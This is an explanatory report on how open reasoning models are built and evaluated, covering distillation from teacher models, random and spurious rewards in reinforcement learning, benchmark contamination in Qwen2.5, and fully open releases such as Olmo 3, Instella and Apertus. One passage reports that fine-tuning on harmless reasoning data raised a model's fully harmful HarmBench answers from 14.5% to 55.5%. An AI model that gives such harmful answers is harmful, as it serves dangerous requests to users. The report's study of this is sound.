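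In some narrow subjects, though, student models have outscored their teachers. Open-R1's 32-billion-parameter model, trained on R1's solutions to programming problems, outscored R1 on problems from the informatics olympiad. In a small legal test, Guha and colleagues had R1 classify Supreme Court opinions as liberal, conservative or neither, five times each, and kept the answers that agreed with the majority. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on those answers was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for R1. Filtering by majority vote can remove a teacher's occasional errors, but it keeps the mistakes the teacher makes consistently, so the student is trained on them.

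A teacher model's habits are harder to filter out than its errors. The training loss weights every token equally, so a student model also learns the teacher's style, its political leanings and sometimes its name. Ai2 filtered out Chinese political values from the reasoning chains it took from other models to train Olmo 3, but a team that can't see a teacher's training data has to guess what else to look for.

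Good behaviour doesn't necessarily carry over when a team copies a model's reasoning, and the student model can lose some of the alignment it started with. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a fully harmful answer 14.5% of the time before training on OpenThoughts3 and 55.5% afterwards. The dataset had no safety examples. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless, so the student didn't necessarily learn to give harmful answers from its teacher, QwQ.

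Guha and colleagues also found that distilled models can be brittle. They changed details of simple word problems, such as the numbers, without changing the method of solution. OpenThinker-32B got nearly every attempt right on two versions and nearly every attempt wrong on another, while OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much more consistent. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning, varied as much as OpenThinker-32B. Guha and colleagues treat this variation as a weakness of distilled models, but it may come from the models' size or their other training.

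### Which models can be teachers?

This kind of distillation requires a teacher whose chain of thought is visible, which rules out most of the strongest models. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary and hid the full chain, partly for competitive reasons. Other closed developers have since done much the same. A summary is probably a poor substitute, given how much worse student models became when OpenThoughts shortened the chains. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also forbid competitors to train on their models' answers.

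Hiding the reasoning chains of closed models may have hindered outsiders less in 2025 than one would expect. Guha and colleagues had access to Claude 3.7's reasoning and found the model a worse teacher than R1. Students trained on s1's thousand questions scored 95.4 on MATH-500 with R1's answers, 93.0 with those of Google's Gemini and 87.0 with Claude's. These results are weak evidence about today's closed models, which are far stronger.

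American and European teams that want a strong teacher model with full chains of thought and a permissive licence have therefore usually chosen a Chinese one, as Hugging Face, OpenThoughts and Ai2 all did. The open-weight gpt-oss now gives them an American alternative, and the Alibaba Cloud team's use of it shows that Chinese developers borrow from American models too.

### Inkling and Kimi K2.5

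Thinking Machines, a well-funded company, used data from a Chinese model to train Inkling, the 975-billion-parameter model it released in July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the company's announcement, says post-training began with fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5". It says this step took a small fraction of the computing and that most went to reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) placed the synthetic data in the "final training phase", which is accurate only if the phrase means post-training as a whole, because the company used that data at the start of post-training.

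Fine-tuning uses much less computing than reinforcement learning but can still have a large effect, as s1 showed by changing a model's behaviour with a thousand examples. Thinking Machines reports that reasoning scores rose steadily throughout reinforcement learning, so the company clearly contributed a good deal itself. But it hasn't published results from a run without the borrowed data, or said how many of the examples came from Kimi.

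Inkling, the finished model, is about level with Kimi K2.5 on reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling scored 97.1 on the 2026 AIME and 87.2 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 95.8 and 87.9 for Kimi. But the two models behave differently. On a test of whether models refuse requests related to weapons and violence, Inkling scored 78.0 and Kimi 54.1. Thinking Machines also trained Inkling to answer directly on often-censored subjects. A student model that goes through long training of its own can evidently lose some of its teacher's behaviors.

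Moonshot released the weights of K2.5 after post-training, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), but Nvidia's page on the model lists the labelling of its training data as "Undisclosed". Thinking Machines used K2.5 to help train Inkling, so it built on a recipe it couldn't inspect, and it disclosed little about its own. Inkling's model card mentions synthetic data without naming Kimi, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* names no teacher at all, so someone who read only those two documents wouldn't know that a Chinese model was involved. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in the data document.

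## How does undisclosed training data distort research on reasoning?

A reinforcement learning method can work on one base model and fail on another because only the first was already trained on useful examples of worked reasoning or on the test questions themselves. If the developer keeps the base model's training data private, outsiders can't check for this and may credit the method with an improvement that came from the data.

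Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They picked one problem from the 2025 AIME, which is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. They fine-tuned one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the correct answer, 117, and trained another copy to avoid it. Then they gave both copies and the original model the same reinforcement learning, with a reward only for 117.

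| Version of the model | Correct before reinforcement learning | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% |
| Unaltered | 3.9% | 10.2% |
| Trained to avoid the answer | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A model that never writes 117 never earns a reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. But when Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for intermediate steps, the unaltered model reached 92.2%. Most attempts to replicate R1, however, rewarded only the final answer, and under that rule a model's earlier training matters a great deal.

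Qwen2.5 became the usual starting point for this research in 2025, including for DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) warns that Qwen2.5 may not be typical of base models. Alibaba used a lot of synthetic data in pretraining, and the base models could already follow instructions and reflect on their own answers. So if a Qwen model reconsiders its work during reinforcement learning, researchers can't assume that the training taught it to.

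Developers' documents rarely establish whether a model's training data overlaps with test questions. None of the 41 entries in Islam and Zaman's audit met the requirement for reporting this overlap, though some developers had reported partial checks. With a fully open model, anyone can search the training data.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the reward itself contributes by training ten models with GRPO on the same questions and changing only the rule for giving rewards. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

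| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin flip decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The wrong-answer reward still carries some information. Shao and colleagues took questions the model usually got wrong and rewarded its most common wrong answer. Such answers are often close to the correct one, and the model still has to work through the problem to reach them. The coin-flip reward carries no information, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Even rewarding one answer in a thousand at random eventually improved performance.

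The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the coin flip. Ai2's OLMo 2 7B improved significantly only with correct rewards and stayed roughly flat with the spurious ones. Meta's Llama 3 models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing code. Before this training, the model wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in as many as 95.6% of its answers. Without any training, making it begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4. The same opening cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, concludes in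 Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much of the effect of reinforcement learning on these Qwen models is to make them use code more.

Code can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model improved just as much on MATH-500 when the team rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

It is also unclear why random rewards should strengthen any habit. The reward doesn't depend on the answer, so GRPO's pushes up and down on each token's probability should cancel. Shao and colleagues think clipping upsets this balance. Once a token's probability has fallen past the lower limit, clipping blocks further pushes down but still allows pushes up. Past the upper limit, it does the reverse. But as the DAPO paper had pointed out, the upper limit has no effect on tokens that are already very likely, so for those tokens clipping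 only ever blocks pushes down. Over many updates, this should strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways and didn't see the same rise in code and accuracy over 650 steps, but the results without clipping varied a lot, and some runs improved by chance. In the first version of the paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they give clipping as the explanation and warn that large gains on Qwen may not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

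### How much of the gain was real?

Part of the gain probably came from a low starting score. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4 using Alibaba's official prompt, and they found that the model was so sensitive to prompts that even meaningless placeholder text could raise its score. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested the same model with settings chosen to suit it and got 64.3. A model that starts at 49.4 and gains 21.4 points ends at 70.8, only 6.5 points above that figure. The two teams used different software, so the comparison is rough. But Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make the same objection to *Spurious Rewards* and several other papers, arguing that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves for free. (Prabhu also worked on *A Sober Look*.)

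Random variation is another problem, especially on the AIME, where each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem will solve nine on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 problems, or 8 points. It could score 40 on one run and 20 on the next. Scores on a real exam vary less, because a model nearly always solves some problems and never solves others, but the range is still wide. R1-Distill 1.5B, the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, averaged 28.7 over ten runs with a standard deviation of 4.8.

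Other details of the test also affect scores. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, and changing the temperature shifted scores by up to 15 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models that other teams had made by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill 1.5B. They used the same hardware and software for every model and ran each AIME exam ten times. The table gives averages and standard deviations for R1-Distill 1.5B and six of the models trained from it.

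| Model | 2024 AIME | 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

Open-RS2 leads the starting model by 2.6 points on the 2024 exam. With ten runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 2.9 points, so the lead could easily be luck. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points is more than three times its standard error, and it also leads by 8.0 points on the 2025 exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that most of these methods brought no meaningful improvement and that only DeepScaleR was robustly better across the tests. This may understate FastCuRL's improvement, since it came close to DeepScaleR on the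 2024 exam and kept a smaller lead on the 2025 one.

Like DAPO's averages, these figures come from repeating the exam, not the training, so they can't show how much a model's score would change if it were retrained.

Reinforcement learning worked better on base models, but the gains were mostly on older tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3 on MATH-500, and three models trained from it scored between 76.5 and 79.4. On the 2024 AIME, the base model scored 20.7 and the trained models scored between 22.7 and 30.7. On the 2025 AIME, the base model scored 8.7 and the trained models scored between 7.8 and 10.7. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. The main exception was the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero, which scored 15.7 on the 2025 AIME, up from zero for its base model.

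*Spurious Rewards* reports the same pattern. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, but on the 2025 exam every reward except the one for correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. The 2025 exam took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the exam's questions can't have been in the training data.

### Had Qwen2.5 seen the test questions?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model had memorized questions without needing its training data. They gave the model the first 60% of each question and checked whether it would write the rest word for word. One question asks for how many whole numbers n greater than 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B saw only the opening, which didn't mention 2²⁴ or perfect powers, yet it completed the question correctly and gave the right answer, 7.

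| Test | Questions completed exactly by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | By Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (another US mathematics competition) | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| 2024 AIME | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| 2025 AIME | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, most of which can't have contained enough information to solve. On LiveMathBench it scored 2.0%. This is very strong evidence that Alibaba's training data contained many older test questions, a problem known as benchmark contamination. Alibaba may have included them unintentionally, since websites and code repositories reproduce popular test questions along with their solutions.

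A contaminated test cannot distinguish a method that teaches reasoning from one that helps a model recall answers. Wu and colleagues think random rewards helped with recall. A memorised answer consists of tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, and clipping favours such tokens.

They tested this with a set of new problems, RandomCalculation. A program strings together whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes into arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps, so no model can have seen them before. The answers often run to many decimal places, and a model would almost never get one exactly right, so the team gave partial credit. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, the reward is

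r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

(The actual formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.) If the correct answer is 6,490.4 and the model gives 6,490.9, it loses 0.25 for being off by 0.5 and almost nothing for the relative error, so it earns about 0.75.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. When the team rewarded mistakes and penalised good answers, performance collapsed.

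### Memory or ability?

Wu and colleagues also considered the explanation that Qwen was good enough at mathematics to benefit from even a meaningless reward. They argue that RandomCalculation rules this out, because a model that strong should also have improved on the new problems.

That inference is premature because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than novelty. They are long calculations, and the model's typical token probability on the ten-step problems is about 0.5, according to the team's figures. The team's account of clipping implies that random rewards have little effect on tokens in that range, whether or not the model has seen the question. A fairer test would use new problems of a kind the model can already partly solve.

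If the model had memorised the answers, its poor scores before training also need explaining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) raises this problem and argues that training on spurious rewards activates memorised shortcuts that the model wasn't using.

Memorisation can explain little of the gain from correct rewards on MinervaMath, another older test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of only 0.4% of the test's questions, yet the three models that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested scored between 30.1 and 34.9, up from 17.3 for the base model. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format.

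In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both contamination and clipping as sufficient explanations. They report similar gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and they calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything directly. In their view, a model that is already accurate writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer of them and do less harm. But they tested mainly on MATH-500, and neither Meta nor Alibaba has released the training data for these models, so they couldn't check directly for contamination either. They also cite researchers who found that random rewards don't reliably help and who attributed the reported gains to how teams ran their tests.

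*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the dispute as open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Nobody outside Alibaba can settle it for Qwen by searching the training data, but researchers can study the same effect in models whose data is public.

### Clean tests with fully open models

Ai2 designed part of the Olmo 3 release for studying reinforcement learning without leaked test questions. Ettinger and colleagues assembled 13,300 mathematics questions for reinforcement learning on the base model and removed any that overlapped with the model's earlier training data or with the tests. To check for leaks, they then trained the base model with random rewards. Its scores stayed flat or fell on every test, which they took as evidence that the test questions had not leaked into training.

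Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution about that conclusion in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used checkpoints that Ai2 had saved while training OLMo 2 7B to follow a single model as its training data changed. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps with reinforcement learning on newly generated school-level arithmetic problems, using either correct or random rewards. Neither reward helped the checkpoint saved after 34 billion tokens of pretraining. For the checkpoint saved at the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards raised the score from 2.5 by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added only 4.3.

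After Ai2 switched to its mid-training data and trained the model on 5 billion tokens of it, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5. The problems were new, so the model can't have memorised them, though it may well have seen many of the same kind.

The effect of random rewards was too erratic to make them a dependable way to train a model. Four of the eight runs from that checkpoint produced most of the gain, ending between 59.0 and 77.5. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and the average gain exceeded 10 points at only three.

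Mao and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' explanation. They took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, generated a set of answers with each, and assigned the rewards by coin flip. Then they trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times each. The table gives the average gains in points.

| Source of the answers | Gain for the pretraining checkpoint | Gain for the mid-training checkpoint |
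|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The two models in each row learned from the same answers with the same rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by accident was also the same. The mid-training checkpoint still gained several times as much as the other model. The difference between the rows shows that the quality of the answers matters, but something the model learned from a small amount of mid-training data also matters.

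In another experiment, the team replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, random rewards raised a later checkpoint's score from 20.5 to as high as 68.5. When they also removed the instruction, no run scored above 23. The model had no problems to solve in either case, so the training probably strengthened a general way of answering mathematics questions that the model had already learned.

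This supports the second reading of the Qwen results, in which reinforcement learning brings out an ability from earlier training. It doesn't overturn Wu and colleagues' evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen the questions in MATH-500. Both effects could have contributed to the 21.4 points, but nobody can tell how much each one did without Alibaba's data.

It also weakens random rewards as a test for contamination. A gain doesn't prove that the questions leaked, and because the effect is so erratic, the lack of a gain is only weak evidence that they didn't. Mao and colleagues found large gains from random rewards at late mid-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, where Ettinger and colleagues had found none with the finished base model. The difference may come from the tests, since Ai2's included the much harder AIME. Ai2's direct comparison of the questions with the training data is better evidence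 that its tests are clean, and others can repeat it.

Random rewards can also make a model much worse. Clay and colleagues trained a fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 86% to about 32%. The same kind of training on a narrow set of prompts improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Clay and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model more certain of whatever it already tends to do, which helps only if those tendencies are good. That fits Qwen, but it doesn't explain very well why the Olmo model, which was already right 86% of the time, got so much worse.

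Base models with the same test score can improve by very different amounts under the same training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo 2 checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%. If a team chose between two base models with undisclosed training data by comparing their scores, it could miss a difference this large and attribute the result to its algorithm.

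Researchers can look for the cause when mid-training data is public. Ettinger and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to two early versions of Olmo 3 with different mid-training mixes. One learned to write longer answers, while the other, which was trained on too little reasoning data, didn't learn to go back over its work or check its answers.

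## How far behind are fully open reasoning models, and how much of the delay comes from secrecy?

Ai2 released Olmo 3 on November 20, 2025. On Interconnects, Lambert presented the larger version as the first fully open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters or more. By that measure, fully open development was ten months behind DeepSeek's R1. Secrecy probably accounts for only a few of those months. Ai2 was also a small organisation with much less computing power than the companies it was trying to catch, and it had to build a new base model.

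The gap now depends on which models one compares. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Fully open models are further back, partly because they are smaller. The larger version of Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model released in October 2026, has 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Fully open models do much better against open-weight models of their own size, and sometimes outperform them.

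### Before and after R1

At the end of 2024, the best public post-training recipe was close to what the leading open-weight developers were doing. Ai2 had released that recipe, Tülu 3, in November. It trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with supervised fine-tuning on curated prompts, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term the Tülu 3 paper introduced. Ai2 was trying to beat Meta's own six-round post-training of Llama 3. Lambert says in Interconnects that Ai2's version was simpler largely because Ai2 couldn't expand its organisation as far as Meta could. In December, DeepSeek published V3, with what Lambert considers a remarkably similar mix of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

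Ai2 then applied the recipe to its own base models, and by Timbers's dates OLMo 2 came out about a month after Tülu 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters that were competitive with Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 at similar sizes. A lab that still employs the people who wrote its recipe can evidently apply it to another model very quickly.

R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main part of post-training. Ai2 could read the order of R1's stages in January 2025, but instead of rebuilding them, it added reasoning to the three stages it already had. Lambert thinks this was easier but had less potential, and that ten months was slow for it, though he would have called the same pace fast for a rebuild of R1. Timbers, who counts nine months, would have liked six but thinks nine is respectable for a new model. Lambert also doubts that R1's procedure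 would have helped much with models as small as Olmo's. That fits DeepSeek's result at 32 billion parameters, where distillation clearly beat reinforcement learning.

Both men worked on Olmo 3, and they attribute the delay mostly to Ai2 itself. Lambert says that the complexity of the work was "pushing against the limits" of what Ai2 could organise, and that this is also why the recipe stayed simple.

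Olmo 3 Think 32B narrowed but did not close the gap to Qwen 3 32B, which Alibaba had released in April 2025. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo was trained on about a sixth as many tokens. Ai2 released all of the model's training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. The data include the post-training data and Dolma 3, the 6-trillion-token pretraining dataset described in Ai2's press release on Business Wire. Alibaba hasn't even released the base model for Qwen 3 32B.

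Three weeks later Ai2 released Olmo 3.1, which it had trained with more of the same reinforcement learning. Data Phoenix reports gains of more than 5 points on the AIME, 4 on logic puzzles and over 20 on an instruction-following test. Ai2 made these gains by training for longer, without needing other labs' undisclosed methods.

Much of Olmo 3's post-training data also came from Qwen and DeepSeek models, whose own training is secret. By releasing R1's weights, DeepSeek probably shortened the delay before a fully open reasoning model this good appeared, even if withholding its training data lengthened it.

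### From Olmo 3 to Apertus 1.5

| Date | Release | How open | What it matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Tülu 3 | Open post-training on Meta's base models | Similar in method to DeepSeek V3 |
| December 2024 | OLMo 2 | Fully open | Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 at similar sizes |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | OpenAI's o1 on the AIME |
| November 2025 | Instella-Math, 3B | Fully open | Led fully open models of its size on one reasoning test |
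| November 2025 | Olmo 3 Think, 32B | Fully open | Close to Qwen 3 32B |
| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550B | Mostly open | GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5 397B |
| September 2026 | Instella-MoE Think, 16B | Fully open | Olmo 3 7B Think and, on average, Qwen3.5-4B |
| October 2026 | Apertus 1.5, 8B and 70B | Fully open | Ahead of its class in following instructions, at 8B |

The Institute of Foundation Models also released K2-Horizon in 2026, so the list isn't complete.

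The chipmaker AMD built both Instella models. *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) showed that Instella-Math, a 3-billion-parameter model, could improve through several stages of GRPO on open data alone. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a part of the network called a router sends each token through only a few of many small subnetworks, or "experts". It has 16 billion parameters but uses 2.8 billion for any one token.

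Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, compared it with other small models:

| Test | Instella-MoE Think | Olmo 3 7B Think | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME | 76.9 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| 2025 AIME | 73.4 | 69.2 | 51.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 54.3 | 51.9 | 40.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 61.2 | 45.5 | 69.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81.3 | 79.1 | 87.1 |
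| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.7 | 90.4 | 64.5 |
| **Average of twelve tests** | **73.2** | **72.0** | **69.7** |

R1 scored 79.8 on the 2024 AIME, so fully open models a small fraction of its size are now only a few points behind it on that exam. Qwen is stronger in general knowledge and science, but the comparison with it is less certain because its mathematics scores look suspiciously low. The AMD team's table labels the Gemma models as running in thinking mode but not Qwen, so the team may have tested Qwen without its long reasoning.

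Larger open-weight models had already gone well past these scores. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, with 309 billion parameters, scored 94.1 on the 2025 AIME in January 2026.

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre developed Apertus 1.5. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers started from their own 2025 models, trained them on 2 to 4 trillion more tokens, and added images and audio. They post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and preference training. The 8-billion-parameter model had a final stage based on a published charter of principles. Users can switch on a thinking mode, which raises the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points.

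The team released a saved model from each stage, so anyone can compare them, along with the fine-tuning mix and preference pairs. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in ability. Catching up is harder under their own rules, which are to train only on openly available data, leave out material with restrictive licences, and remove pages from old web crawls if the site's owner has since opted out.

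Nemotron 3 Ultra is much closer to the leading open-weight models. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia released the base and finished models, a reward model, training recipes, reinforcement learning environments (tasks with a setting to work in and a way to score the result) and a collection of post-training data. Three months later, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) released the data, problems, code and checkpoints for training Ultra on olympiad mathematics. Outsiders can now repeat that training from the same starting point.

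Nvidia still has not released some of Ultra's training data. Its list of released checkpoints also omits more than ten specialist models it used to train Ultra, and these have become an important part of the recipe.

### Many specialists, one student

In 2025 an outsider who wanted to copy R1's method needed to get one reinforcement learning procedure working. In 2026 several leading developers switched to multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which specialist models correct a single student's own answers, token by token. *Nash-MOPD* (2026) averages the KL divergence between the student and the specialists over every token in a batch of answers:

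L = [ Σ_i Σ_t KL(π_S(· | s_t) ‖ π_T(· | s_t)) ] / Σ_i N_i

The index i runs over the student's answers, t runs over the tokens in each answer, and N_i is the length of answer i. The state s_t is the prompt plus everything the student has written so far. As before, π_S is the student and π_T is the relevant specialist. Because the formula averages over tokens, a subject with long answers has more influence than its share of the prompts would give it.

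Suppose the student is working on the dice problem and has just written "The number of possible rolls is". To keep the sum short, assume the next token can only be 36, which is right, or 12, which someone would get by adding the number of faces on each die.

| Next token | Student's probability | Specialist's probability | log(specialist / student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.41 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 |

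The divergence at this position is

KL = 0.6 · log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31

If training moves the student to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence falls to about 0.01. Researchers call this the "reverse" KL because the student's probabilities, not the teacher's, weight the sum.

A real model chooses among 100,000 tokens or more, so some developers score only the token that the student actually wrote:

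A_t = log π_T(y_t | s_t) − log π_S(y_t | s_t)

They then use A_t as the advantage in an ordinary reinforcement learning program. The token 12 scores −1.39 and becomes less likely, while 36 scores +0.41 and becomes more likely. The student writes 36 in 60% of cases and 12 in the other 40%, so the average score is 0.6 × 0.41 − 0.4 × 1.39, or about −0.31. This average is the negative of the KL divergence, so raising it lowers the divergence.

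GRPO gives one reward for a whole answer, while a specialist scores every token for the student, even in a wrong answer. This stage also doesn't require a known correct answer.

The student can end up about as good as its teachers. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which introduced the method, compares the student before and after with the best teacher for each test:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
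|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 AIME | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student closed at least most of the gap with the specialist on the first three tests, but less than a third of it on BrowseComp. The difference in training may partly explain this, since the BrowseComp teacher came from supervised fine-tuning and the other three from reinforcement learning.

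It isn't clear that this kind of distillation is essential. Microsoft trained three specialists for its MAI-Thinking-1 model and combined them by fine-tuning on their written answers. The published outlines for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 don't include the method either, though Lambert warns that companies may do things they don't describe. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites one group that trained text specialists from a shared base. The group found that fine-tuning on fixed answers did as well as distillation when its settings were well chosen, and that averaging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. In another group's experiment, averaging the weights equally closed less than half of the gap between the student and the teachers. But all of these alternatives also start with a set of specialists.

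### Rebuilding the specialists

The formula contains π_T, so nobody can compute it without a teacher. An outsider can download the finished student and use that as the teacher instead. That would copy the model, with the same drawbacks as other distillation, and wouldn't show how the developer trained it.

To repeat the developer's method, an outsider would have to train the specialist models. Xiaomi trained its tool-use specialists on about 120,000 coding tasks, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general tasks. A developer that withholds its specialists is in effect withholding the results of six, ten or twelve separate training projects.

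Specialists may need to suit the student as well as be good. Nvidia attributes its trouble with mismatched teachers to differences in reasoning habits, which mean that the student's text is unlike the teacher's own and the teacher's scores become unreliable. Timbers recalls a paper that found the student should learn from early versions of a specialist before the finished one, for example from checkpoints at 250 and 500 steps before the one at 1,000. If that is right, an outsider would need a series of checkpoints for every specialist.

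Even small settings change the target. For the second distillation stage of a newer model, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia mixed the specialist's probabilities with the student's own, giving the specialist a weight of 0.2. In the dice example, this would make the target for 36 0.66 (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) instead of 0.9. Nvidia published this weight and the share given to each teacher, including 30% for one trained for alignment. Someone with the same teachers could make good use of these details, but for anyone else they are only a starting point, because a weight of 0.2 may suit one set of specialists and not another.

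Lambert has asked Nvidia to release some of its specialist models, along with the student model from just before distillation. Researchers could then study the merging step by itself without first paying for more than ten training runs. He and Timbers spent several minutes of their discussion working out which checkpoint one column of Nvidia's results table referred to.

AMD provides a small example that outsiders can repeat. Liu and colleagues trained one specialist model to teach the student to follow instructions. For everything else, they used the original student model as the teacher, to keep the student from forgetting what it already knew.

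| Model | IFEval | 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 77.1 | 73.2 |
| Instruction-following specialist | 84.1 | 65.2 |
| Student after distillation | 83.7 | 73.4 |

The specialist got better at following instructions but worse at mathematics. The student gained nearly all of the improvement without getting worse at mathematics. AMD's list of released checkpoints doesn't include this specialist either, but the omission matters much less than in Nvidia's case because someone else could train a similar model. The specialist's prompts, starting model, reward rules and number of steps are all public, and AMD trained it on 24 processors.

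### Compute

Olmo 3 was also limited by a lack of computing power, which no disclosure could have fixed. The Olmo 3.1 run ended only because Ai2 ran out of it. Ai2 won $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia in 2025, but the first computers from that award did not come online until May 2026, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026).

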